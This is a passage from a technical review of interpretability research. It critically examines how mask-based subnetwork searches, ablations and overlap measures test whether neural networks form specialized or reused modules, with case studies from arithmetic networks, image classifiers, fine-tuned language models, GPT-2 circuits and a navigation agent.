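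The random-network control can therefore show that training made the weights useful for a task, but not that the intact network uses the subnetwork to perform it. A network trained only to multiply would still learn to read digits, and a mask might make an adder from that ability far more easily than from random weights. The adder would pass the control even though the full network never adds.

The result also depends on how the random weights are chosen. Ramanujan and colleagues found that changing the distribution of these weights changed accuracy on ImageNet by more than five points. A poorly chosen distribution would make the trained network look better than it should. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would be a fairer control, because it preserves their sizes and signs but destroys their arrangement.

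### Comparing masks of equal sparsity

The number of possible masks depends on the share of weights kept. Out of 100 weights, there are about 10^29 ways to keep 50 but only about 10^13 ways to keep 10. Consistent with this, Ramanujan and colleagues found that keeping between 30 and 70 per cent of the random weights worked best on CIFAR-10. Masks used to compare a trained network with a random one should therefore keep the same share of weights in both.

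Masks trained with the same sparsity penalty can keep different numbers of weights, because the number also depends on how much removing weights raises the task loss. The choice of penalty can also reverse which model scores higher. At the strongest setting Cao and colleagues tried, part-of-speech accuracy was 86.10 per cent with the random encoder and 84.86 with the trained one. A stronger penalty had the opposite effect on named-entity recognition, where raising it from the weakest setting to the second strongest cut the fully random model's score from 30.83 to 3.41, while the trained model still scored 72.26.

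The networks being compared must also be the same size. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened a random network but kept the same number of weights in the subnetwork, accuracy rose. The mask could therefore have created even a small module, since there are more than 10^3,000 ways to choose 1,000 weights from a layer of 640,000.

Comparing a trained mask with a random mask of equal sparsity is a much weaker test. It rules out that deleting weights alone is enough, but Zhou and colleagues showed that a trained mask beats a random one even in an untrained network. Matching sparsity makes the gap between trained and random networks easier to interpret, but it provides no evidence about whether the intact network uses the subnetwork.

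### Removing the subnetwork from the intact network

Ablation tests more directly whether a mask finds a subnetwork or creates one. If the search built an adder from weights that had little to do with addition, the full network should still be able to add without them. Lepori and colleagues, who also use random models as a control, therefore invert each mask to delete the subnetwork and keep the remaining weights. In the arithmetic network, deleting the addition subnetwork harmed addition far more than multiplication, which would be hard to explain if the mask had only selected weights the network wasn't using.

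Such a result supports the claim that the intact network depends on these weights for addition, but it doesn't show that the weights work the same way in isolation. A mask might keep the weights that read the digits for addition, then combine their outputs along a path that the full network never uses. Deleting the mask's weights would still stop the full network from adding, because it could no longer read the digits.

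An ablation that causes no damage is also ambiguous if the network is redundant. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes networks more robust to ablation, so Lepori and colleagues trained their vision models without it.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, cite the strong lottery ticket hypothesis to warn that pruning by setting parts of a model to zero might "simply learn a new solution". Their masks instead replace a part's activation with its value on a slightly altered prompt. They train the mask both to reproduce the full model's output probabilities and to prefer the correct answer. Reproducing the probabilities is a stricter requirement than getting the answers right, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the search still optimizes for performance. Masks over weights are also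 still used, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which looks for subnetworks with the method of Cao and colleagues.

### Limiting what a mask can express

A mask with M separate switches can select at most 2^M different functions. Pensia and colleagues use this kind of count to prove that their logarithmic width is close to the minimum for shallow networks. The same reasoning suggests limiting the number of switches as another control, because a search over fewer switches is less able to create a subnetwork.

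A mask that switches whole neurons on and off involves fewer choices than one that switches individual weights, but it can also be less powerful. Malach and colleagues prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer, choosing neurons is no more powerful than leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron, whereas choosing individual weights can. Their proof does not cover neuron masks in deeper networks.

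Cao and colleagues varied the number of switches in a mask over 72 matrices in BERT, each 768 by 768. One switch per weight gives 42 million switches, one per neuron gives 55,296, and one per matrix gives 72. Even with 72 switches, the mask achieved high accuracy on parts of speech and dependencies, while the conventional probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

So few switches can hold very little information about grammar, so most of the ability must come from elsewhere. The trained weights are one source, and the classification head, which the 72 bits do not include, is another. In the random-encoder control, the head and a much more flexible neuron mask together scored only 54 per cent on dependencies, so the head alone is unlikely to explain the high accuracy.

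However, coarse masks are less useful for locating modules. A mask that switches a whole matrix on or off can show that parsing depends on that matrix, but it cannot isolate a parser within it. Neuron masks cannot separate functions that share a neuron. Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem by masking individual weights, but this gives the search the most freedom of the three.

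## Whether different tasks use different weights

Two tasks, such as addition and multiplication, could share all, some, or none of a network's weights, and the overlap may differ from one layer to the next.

Researchers measure specialization in two ways. Overlap measures such as IoU measure how much the parts of the network found for two tasks overlap. Performance measures test how the part found for task *i* affects accuracy on task *j*. Let K(i, j) be the accuracy on task *j* when the network keeps only part *i*, and let R(i, j) be the drop in accuracy on task *j* when the experimenter removes part *i*. In a double dissociation, R(1, 1) and R(2, 2) are large, while R(1, 2) and R(2, 1) are small.

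The matching pattern in K is easier to obtain. Suppose two tasks share nine tenths of their weights and each needs its own remaining tenth. Keeping only one task's weights ruins the other task, so the tasks look cleanly specialized under K. But removing either task's weights destroys both tasks, because both sets include the shared weights.

### Addition and multiplication

The arithmetic task of Csordás and colleagues favours sharing weights, since addition and multiplication have the same inputs and outputs. Measured by K, however, the two operations look completely separate. The mask trained for each operation removed weights that the other needs. The feed-forward network scored 100 per cent on addition and 0 on multiplication with the addition mask, and 1 per cent on addition and 100 on multiplication with the multiplication mask. The LSTM's results were almost the same, with 3 and 2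 per cent on the operation its mask had not been trained for.

The separation is much weaker when measured by R. With the inverted masks, multiplication in the feed-forward network partly survived the loss of the addition weights, but addition did not survive the loss of the multiplication weights, which is at best half of a double dissociation. In the LSTM, neither task survived the loss of the other's weights.

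The masks overlap more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the outer layers may contain a switch that selects the operation.

The arithmetic suggests why the multiplication mask is 3.8 times as large as the addition mask. If the two numbers are 10a + b and 10c + d, the last two digits of their product come from

10(ad + bc) + bd,

which requires three products of digits. The last two digits of the sum require only a + c, b + d and a carry.

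Csordás and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the masked networks gave. When they applied the addition mask and asked for a product, the feed-forward network tended to return the sum, while the LSTM tended to return a number that was neither the sum nor the product. They infer that the two operations are more intertwined in the LSTM than in the feed-forward network.

The LSTM's invalid answers could also result from a missing input rather than entangled operations. While a mask trains on addition alone, the input neuron that signals multiplication is always off, so its outgoing weights have no effect and the sparsity penalty deletes them. When the masked network is then given a multiplication problem, it receives no signal for either operation. The feed-forward network may add whenever only its addition weights remain, while the LSTM may need the signal to compute anything. However,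 the LSTM's near-total failure with either mask inverted fits the original interpretation.

Another test makes it less likely that the masks created new operations. Csordás and colleagues applied a trained mask to roughly half of the layers and left the rest unmasked. If masking had changed how the network computes, the masked layers should produce outputs that the unmasked layers cannot use. Accuracy fell only slightly in the arithmetic network, so the masked and unmasked layers remained compatible.

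Csordás and colleagues conclude that training has some bias towards giving different functions different weights, but that the separation may be too weak to keep the functions from interfering with each other.

### Image classes

Researchers expect less specialization in image classifiers, because many classes share features such as edges and textures. Csordás and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One was a small network with four convolutional layers, and the other was ResNet-110, which reached 93 per cent accuracy.

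They used the leave-one-out masks described earlier, one for each missing class, but kept the full task's mask in the output layer, so any damage had to come from the layers that detect features.

In the small network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. In ResNet-110, the fall for some classes approached 100 per cent. The same pattern held for each class in turn, so the results are a set of double dissociations. For example, removing the weights specific to aeroplanes lowers accuracy on aeroplanes but has little effect on trucks, and removing those specific to trucks does the reverse.

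When the weights specific to aeroplanes were removed, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, and all three often appear against a blue background. Trucks and cars, which both have tyres and often appear on roads, were also closely related. The network confused cats and dogs with each other, and removing the weights specific to one improved accuracy on the other. The pattern of confusions was similar across the architectures, so Csordás and colleagues attribute it mainly to the data.

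These results suggest that a class depends on both shared features and weights of its own. However, the procedure may exaggerate the role of the class's own weights. When a mask is trained on nine classes, "aeroplane" is never the right answer, but the network still has an aeroplane output, and weakening that output lowers the loss. Training therefore favours deleting weights that support aeroplanes, even if other classes also make some use of them. The cat and dog result fits this explanation, because dogs become easier to classify once the network stops answering "cat". Leaving the missing class's output out of the loss would remove this bias.

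The degree of specialization also depends partly on the training method. The small network used dropout, and without it the damage to the missing class was roughly 30 to 40 per cent smaller.

### Skills that fine-tuning adds

Language models are usually pre-trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned, or trained more briefly on a particular task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues looked for the weights that hold what fine-tuning added (*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, 2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with about 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

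Their method, grafting, copies a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained model:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre-trained.

Here θ is the full list of weights, γ is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The model uses the fine-tuned value where the mask is one and keeps the pre-trained value everywhere else, instead of setting those weights to zero.

Grafts of at most 0.01 per cent of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered more than 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy. The graft scored 92.4 per cent on film reviews, compared with 92.3 for the fully fine-tuned model, and 84.7 per cent on pairs of questions and possible answers, compared with 88.0. For grafts this small, training a mask to select the weights worked much better than choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning.

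A graft differs from the subnetworks described so far because the rest of the model stays in place. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero, even a region containing 90 per cent of the weights failed to perform the task without retraining. The 8,500 weights therefore account for what fine-tuning changed, while the model still depends on the other 100 million to read English.

To compare tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once and learned a graft for each dataset. The grafts overlapped very little. The grafts for two sentiment datasets overlapped more than most pairs, as did those for two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another.

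Low overlap between two tasks' grafts is weak evidence on its own that the tasks use different weights. Two random sets of 5,000 weights out of 100 million would share only 0.25 weights on average. Several different sets may also work well enough for the same task, and a search for a very small graft has to pick one. The search could therefore find different grafts for two tasks even if both rely on a single skill that the model learned in fine-tuning.

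Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also tested each graft on the other tasks, using the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(accuracy with the graft − pre-trained accuracy) / (fully fine-tuned accuracy − pre-trained accuracy).

A graft mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones. Transfer was sometimes one-sided, as with two datasets about recognizing paraphrases, where the graft for one helped with the other but not the reverse. Although the grafts had not been trained to work together, combining those for several tasks kept around 70 per cent of the improvement on those tasks and related ones, while other tasks did not benefit as much.

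All of these are tests of K, in which the experimenter adds a part and sees what the model can do. They don't establish a double dissociation, which would require resetting one task's weights in the fully fine-tuned model and checking that the model can still do the other tasks.

The separation did have a practical use. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three tasks in sequence, accuracy on the first fell from 88.0 to 67.5 per cent. When they restricted each new task to weights outside the earlier grafts, and reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values for each evaluation, accuracy on the first task fell only to 86.5 per cent. Separate modules would be expected to protect tasks from interference in this way, but here the experimenters enforced the separation.

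Fine-tuning also does not always produce small grafts. The results above used plain gradient descent. When a model was fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer, it contained no small graft that performed well unless a penalty discouraged the weights from moving. With eight tasks at once, small and selective grafts appeared even without the penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on many tasks encourages the model to localize its skills.

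### Facts and languages

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched directly for necessary weights in GPT-2, a family of language models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. They used sets of 11 to 40 facts, such as "a house is a building". Each set covered one topic, such as communication or fruit.

They used the same rounded Gumbel-sigmoid mask as Csordás and colleagues but changed what it had to achieve. The loss rewards a mask if, once its weights are gone, the remaining model

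- spreads its guesses evenly when asked to complete the target facts,
- answers other factual prompts as before,
- predicts ordinary text as before, and
- has lost as few weights as possible.

On average, the masks removed about 1.4 per cent of the weights. Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct word. For facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, perplexity rose by 591 on the target facts, fell by 0.2 on the control facts and rose by 0.5 on ordinary text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights raised perplexity by 24 on the target facts and by 15 on the control facts.

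They also tried masks that removed whole neurons by deleting all the weights connected to each. These masks took out 4.7 per cent and were less selective, raising perplexity by 716 on the target facts but also by 22 on the controls. Facts that share a neuron may therefore still depend on different weights, as Csordás and colleagues argued for computations in general.

For each set of facts, this is a single dissociation, because removing the subnetwork harms the target facts and spares the controls. A double dissociation would also require a second subnetwork whose removal harms the controls and spares the target facts. The search also selected for this outcome, just as training a mask to add selects for addition. Even in the smallest model, 1.4 per cent is hundreds of thousands of weights, so the search had many possible ways to disrupt a set of no more than 40 facts.

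Such a mask could disrupt the model's recall of a fact without containing the weights that store it. A model's answer depends on the balance of contributions for and against each possible word. Deleting weights that suppress wrong answers would make the correct one less probable, even if the connection between "house" and "building" remained intact. Comparison with random masks doesn't rule this out, because random masks weren't chosen to cause damage.

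Bayazit and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that removing the subnetworks merely upset a balance in the models, which a little further training might have restored. After the removal, they fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions, changing only a small number of parameters. The models still did poorly on questions that required the removed knowledge.

A multilingual model could handle German and Korean with the same weights or with different ones. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) studies a model fine-tuned on several languages together. It defines a subnetwork as specialized for German to the extent that its predictions on German text rely only on German training examples.

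By this measure, subnetworks for particular languages relied more on training data in their own language than the full model did, which suggests that some modularity had arisen without anyone designing it. The separation was only partial, because once a subnetwork had used the most helpful examples in its own language, it benefited more from examples in other languages, as did the full model. The measure tracks the influence of training data, not the damage from removing a part, so it can show that a subnetwork relies more on one language but cannot show a double dissociation.

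### Kinds of reasoning in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in both directions across 46 tasks. They tested six openly available models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains, with eight in language, twenty in formal reasoning, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. These domains follow neuroscience, where separate networks in the human brain support each kind of task.

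The unit here is the neuron, specifically those in the feed-forward part of each transformer layer. Each problem comes as a pair that differs in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues score every neuron by

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that neuron's activation. The product estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron took its value from the other problem. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the changed detail and also influences the answer.

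For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Two tasks in the same domain had an average IoU of 12.9 per cent, against 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means that tasks in the same domain shared nearly a quarter of their neurons and tasks in different domains about 6 per cent. Even the overlap between domains is far above chance, since two random selections of one neuron in a thousand would have an IoU of around 0.05 per cent. Two domains might also use separate directions of joint activity in the neurons they share, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla found in recurrent networks.

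Han and colleagues then took the neurons selected for one task and replaced their activations while the model worked on a different task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in this domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
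| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a double dissociation between language and the reasoning domains, though it is weaker for physical reasoning. Social reasoning shows the same pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant.

The design avoids a weakness of the fact and arithmetic masks. Han and colleagues chose neurons for one task and always measured the damage on another, so the selection did not favour neurons that spare other domains. Neuron sets from other domains are also a control because they contain about the same number of highly ranked neurons.

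The domains look more separate when only the most influential neurons are counted. Among the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap within a domain was 5.4 times the overlap between domains, but among the top 5 per cent it was only 1.4 times. In one model, ablating the top 5 per cent for one domain lowered performance by 43 points in that domain and by nearly 17 in the others. The most influential neurons are therefore quite specialized, but each task also uses a larger number of weaker neurons that several domains share.

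The size of the damage depends on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When they used an average value instead, the loss in the same model fell from 14.9 points to 1.8 within physical reasoning, and from 19.6 to 6.2 within language. Damage was still greater within domains than between them, but these smaller losses are a better guide to how necessary the neurons are.

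The grouping could simply reflect similar wording among tasks in the same domain. Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the result with the four domains, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, and grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for that measure, though less strongly than when they controlled for cruder measures of wording.

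They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails at reasoning. They found only the division between language and everything else, so the prompts alone are unlikely to produce the four groups. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because larger models also represent sentence meaning in more detail.

The tests of similarity covered only the prompts, but the answers might matter too. Han and colleagues score neurons at the last position before the answer, and many of the formal tasks end in a number. Neurons that help produce numbers could therefore look like neurons for formal reasoning, much as addition and multiplication share weights near their common outputs. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the formal tasks also include logical statements and answers spelled out in words.

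### Tasks in a navigation agent

Tasks can also share nearly all their weights. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) examined a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus. The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. It estimates the total reward each action will bring. Context inputs, one per species, specify the target, and exactly one is on at a time.

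For each target, Liu and colleagues trained a binary mask over individual weights to reproduce the full network's reward estimates while keeping few weights. They did the same in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent collects objects of a given colour.

| | MiniGrid | Underwater simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed by pruning | 12.8% | 33.4% |
| Remaining weights shared by all tasks | 96.8% | 98.2% |
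| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Task-specific weights that lead from context inputs | 81.3% | 85.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network learned common navigation skills and uses the context inputs to tell the tasks apart. This is plausible, since steering to a crab requires the same skills as steering to a shell.

But the encoding guarantees part of the result. While a mask trains on the crab task, the inputs for the shell and the octopus are always zero, so the weights on those inputs cannot affect the reward estimates and the penalty removes them. Every mask will therefore drop the other tasks' context weights, however the rest of the network is organized. The small number of task-specific weights elsewhere in the network is more informative.

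The amount of sharing found also depends on how hard the search prunes. The masks kept two thirds of the weights in the underwater environment and seven eighths in MiniGrid. With masks this large, some of the apparent sharing may come from a weak pruning penalty. Reproducing every reward estimate is also harder than choosing the right action, and may require more weights.

The contrast with the nearly disjoint grafts in RoBERTa is smaller than it appears, because the two overlaps are measured over different sets of weights. The RoBERTa overlap includes only the few thousand weights that each graft changes, not the rest of the pre-trained model that all the grafts rely on. If it included every weight a task uses, the RoBERTa tasks would also share almost everything. The overlap in the navigation network includes the weights for the skills that its tasks have in common.

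Performance on the other tasks gives mixed support for specialization. In MiniGrid, most subnetworks did best on their own colour, although the blue subnetwork was weaker and less consistent. Underwater, the full network had learned a mediocre strategy that performed about equally on every target, and the subnetworks performed similarly. Liu and colleagues measured overlap and K but did not remove any task's weights from the full network, so they have not shown a double dissociation. They propose randomly deleting context connections from the intact network as a next step.

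## Whether the same function uses the same weights

A network reuses a function when the same weights or components compute it in several places or tasks. A network with two adders and a multiplier, each with its own weights, is highly specialized but has no reuse, because the two adders don't share weights. Reuse also doesn't require composition, because one adder can compute two sums even if neither is an input to the other.

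Researchers test for reuse with the same masks and ablations. A double dissociation between two tasks suggests that the network is modular if the tasks need different functions, but that it learned the same function twice if both tasks need it.

### Adding two pairs of numbers

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own 40 input neurons and 20 output neurons. Both pairs came from the same range, so a single adder could handle both.

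A feed-forward network cannot send both pairs through one adder at once, because the two signals would interfere. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. They ran one version of the LSTM experiment with both pairs present at every step, so the network could add them in any order, and another with one pair for three steps and then the other. They then trained a mask for each pair and inverted it. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with chance at 1.

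| Network | Weights removed | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Pair 1's | 20 | 94 |
| Feed-forward | Pair 2's | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Pair 1's | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Pair 2's | 99 | 2 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Pair 1's | 4 | 96 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Pair 2's | 99 | 3 |

Pair 2's scores stay high after pair 1's weights are removed, which suggests that the two pairs use separate adders, since removing a shared adder should make both pairs fail. Pair 1's low scores are less informative, because removing its weights also removes its connections to the inputs and outputs, so it would fail either way. The masks for the two pairs also had few weights in common.

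Csordás and colleagues repeated the test, but inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and applied the full-task mask to the input and output layers. With pair 1's hidden weights removed, the feed-forward network scored 7 per cent on pair 1 and 62 per cent on pair 2. The LSTM that received both pairs together scored 16 per cent on pair 1 and 97 per cent on pair 2. The separation therefore extends into the hidden layers, although it is less clean in the feed-forward network.

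In a third version, the input and output layers kept all their connections, and removing pair 1's hidden weights left accuracy at around 90 per cent on both pairs. The remaining hidden weights could evidently still add pair 1, but only with input and output connections that the full-task mask had discarded. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each do the sum, which would mean that it learned to add more than twice. They leave the cause open.

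Csordás and colleagues checked that their search could detect sharing, because a search that always returned separate masks would produce the same low overlap. They copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's in a trained feed-forward network, which made the two pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. This control also shows that one adder is enough for both pairs when the network receives them one at a time, so the task did not require the second adder that training produced.

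### Scrambled digits

In the second experiment, Csordás and colleagues made eleven tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task rearranges the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. A network that has learned one task needs only a new first layer for the next, because the old first-layer weights would give exactly the same results if they were rearranged in the same way as the pixels.

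The network learned the tasks in sequence. For each one, Csordás and colleagues trained the weights and a mask together, froze the weights the mask kept, and reset the unused ones to random values for the next task. They reset the whole first layer every time, so that it could learn to undo each task's rearrangement.

Later tasks shared less than 20 per cent of the weights above the first layer while the network had free weights, though ideally they would have shared all of them. Sharing rose only when a layer filled up. The output layer, which has just 640 weights, filled up first.

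In a follow-up, Csordás and colleagues biased the masks towards old weights by giving weights from the previous task an initial keep probability of 0.88 and new ones 0.5 or 0.27. Sharing in the later layers then rose considerably, more so with 0.27. The old weights were therefore usable, but the search didn't select them without the bias. They point out that such a bias is rarely possible, because it requires knowing in advance which weights to reuse.

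The procedure may also discourage reuse. Training on a new task can only keep or drop a frozen weight, but it can set a free weight to any value. Gradient descent may therefore build a new solution more easily than it fits the first layer to an old one. Ordinary training on all tasks at once avoids this imbalance, but the double-addition network was trained that way and still duplicated its adder.

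### Why sharing might be hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing, which means getting data to a shared module and getting its results back out. Some modular architectures have a built-in mechanism for this. In an ordinary network, data can move only through weights, which also transform it. Carrying a number across a layer unchanged requires a special pattern of weights, such as a single connection of strength 1 from each neuron to its counterpart in the next layer. Csordás and colleagues found that networks rarely learn such patterns.

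In the double-addition network, a 3 in the first pair switches on one input neuron, whose random initial weights produce a pattern in the first hidden layer. A 3 in the second pair switches on a different neuron and produces an unrelated pattern. For the pairs to share an adder, training would have to make the two patterns alike. But if the network has room for two adders, the loss on each pair can fall to zero while the patterns remain different. Separate inputs and outputs therefore make duplication the easier solution, though not a necessary one.

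Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that separate inputs and outputs bias the network against sharing. They expected it to share anyway, because they assumed routing would be easier to learn than addition. By contrast, in the network that both adds and multiplies, the two operations share many weights near their common inputs and outputs. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

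This conclusion is plausible, but the first experiment uses different functions with shared inputs and outputs, while the second uses the same function with separate ones, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of either difference. A network that added one pair of numbers and multiplied another, through separate inputs and outputs, would help test whether the similarity of the functions matters. If its two masks overlapped as little as those for double addition, similarity would appear to make no difference.

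Later work tested the routing explanation by changing the architecture. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, used a task in which a network applies a chain of functions to one of eight symbols, looking up each result in a memorized table. Their transformer uses the same weights in every layer and has a copy gate, *g*, which mixes the layer's output with its input:

new state = g · output + (1 − g) · input.

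When *g* is 0, the data passes through unchanged. After training on chains of up to five functions, the model was perfect on chains of nine or ten. Without the gate, the same model scored 15 or 16 per cent, depending on the order in which it received the chain, while guessing would score 12.5. This is good evidence that passing data on unchanged is a real obstacle for transformers. It is weaker evidence on whether networks share weights by themselves, because the architecture forces every layer to use the same weights.

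Shared weights also help only if the data is in a form they can use. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, divided the functions into two groups. In one version, each training example used functions from a single group, and the test examples alternated between groups. The Neural Data Router exceeded 95 per cent accuracy in only 8 of 25 training runs. In a failed run, the network represented the symbol 6 differently depending on which group's function had produced it, and functions in one group had never received the other group's version during training. In successful runs, each symbol had a single representation.

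A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the chain in both directions, solved this version in every run, so the obstacle depends on the architecture. The LSTMs in the double-addition experiment still learned two adders. One difference is that all functions in the table-lookup task use the same codes for input and output symbols, which puts some pressure on the network to represent them alike.

Standard transformers may also duplicate a function because each layer has its own weights. Csordás and colleagues noted in 2020 that such a model could use one multiplier for both products in a·b + c·d, because it can compute them in the same layer. For a·b·c, it would need a second multiplier in a later layer, because the second multiplication depends on the result of the first.

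*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found this kind of duplication in transformers that learned to combine two facts, such as a song's singer and that singer's birthplace. The model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. It stores a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if training used that fact as a second step, so it cannot use a fact it has seen only in isolation as the second step of a new question. A variant that shares parameters between layers did better on such questions. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) similarly attributes this failure in standard transformers to a mismatch between the representations in independent layers.

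### Attention heads that serve two tasks

The best evidence for reuse comes from language models and concerns whole components. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each moving information between words in its own way. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks.

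The first task is indirect object identification. The prompt introduces Matthew and Robert and ends just before naming the person Robert gives a ring to, so the model should continue with "Matthew". In the second task, the prompt describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. It also includes one worked example. The model always preferred the right name in the first task, but it picked the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time in the second.

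Merullo and colleagues looked for each task's circuit, the components and connections that carry it out. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its value on another prompt, and measured the effect on the answer or on a chosen later head. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repetition, of Robert's name in the name task and of the object in the colour task. Both end with mover heads, which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the step between. For names, three inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. For colours, three content-gatherer heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question concerns.

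Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent for either task, 25 ranked there for both, an overlap of 78 per cent. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues analysed two less similar tasks. One is to give a year later than a given year, and 4 of the 18 components in its circuit also belonged to the colour circuit. The other is to name a country's capital, and 4 of the 16 components in its circuit, all mover heads, also belonged to both the name and colour circuits. These are shares of one circuit's components. They would be lower as shares of the components in either circuit, which is how the 78 per cent was calculated.

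Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads work together the same way in both tasks. The three inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that directly lowers the probability of whatever word it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

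The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervention gives the model information about which answers are wrong. The fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, as expected of a head that suppresses whatever it attends to. The response of the mover heads is stronger evidence, because the name circuit predicts it. When Merullo and colleagues redirected the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. The link between the two sets of heads therefore seems to work on colours as well as names.

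However, both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, so some of the overlap may come from producing the answer rather than working it out. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds partial reuse between symbolic and natural-language prompts, but both kinds of prompt require a yes or a no, so the shared heads might similarly only be handling that answer. The paper also warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

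Overlap falls in larger versions of GPT-2. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The heads still had similar roles in GPT-2 XL, where four of the top ten for names also acted as mover heads on colours, although other heads had more influence on that task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths to the same result. If so, the larger model contains several interchangeable copying heads and uses them in different proportions for each task.

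However, low overlap between circuits does not always mean separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequency to extract 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To show that two tasks use different mechanisms, researchers therefore also need to test each circuit on the other task.

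### Transplanting a subnetwork

Another way to test whether a subnetwork is reusable is to move it into a new network. Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) do this in *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, using a method they call Subtask Induction. They train a mask for a subtask, copy the weights it keeps into a new network with the same architecture, and set the remaining weights randomly. They then train only those remaining weights on a new task. If the subnetwork is useful, the new network should need fewer examples to learn solutions that use it. This preference for some solutions over others is called an inductive bias.

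In the main arithmetic experiment, small transformers first learned to compute the remainder of a + ab after division by 7. Zhang and colleagues then found a subnetwork that computes only ab, using 3.2 to 7.7 per cent of the weights in the layers they masked. The new task was a² + ab, which also needs ab.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the new task ambiguous. In 1,000 of the training examples, a was equal to b, so 2a², 2b² and a² + b² fit them equally well. They then varied the number of extra examples that revealed the correct rule. With 1,000 of these, networks with the transplanted subnetwork were almost perfect, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6 per cent. Transplanting the whole original network worked no better than transplanting the subnetwork.

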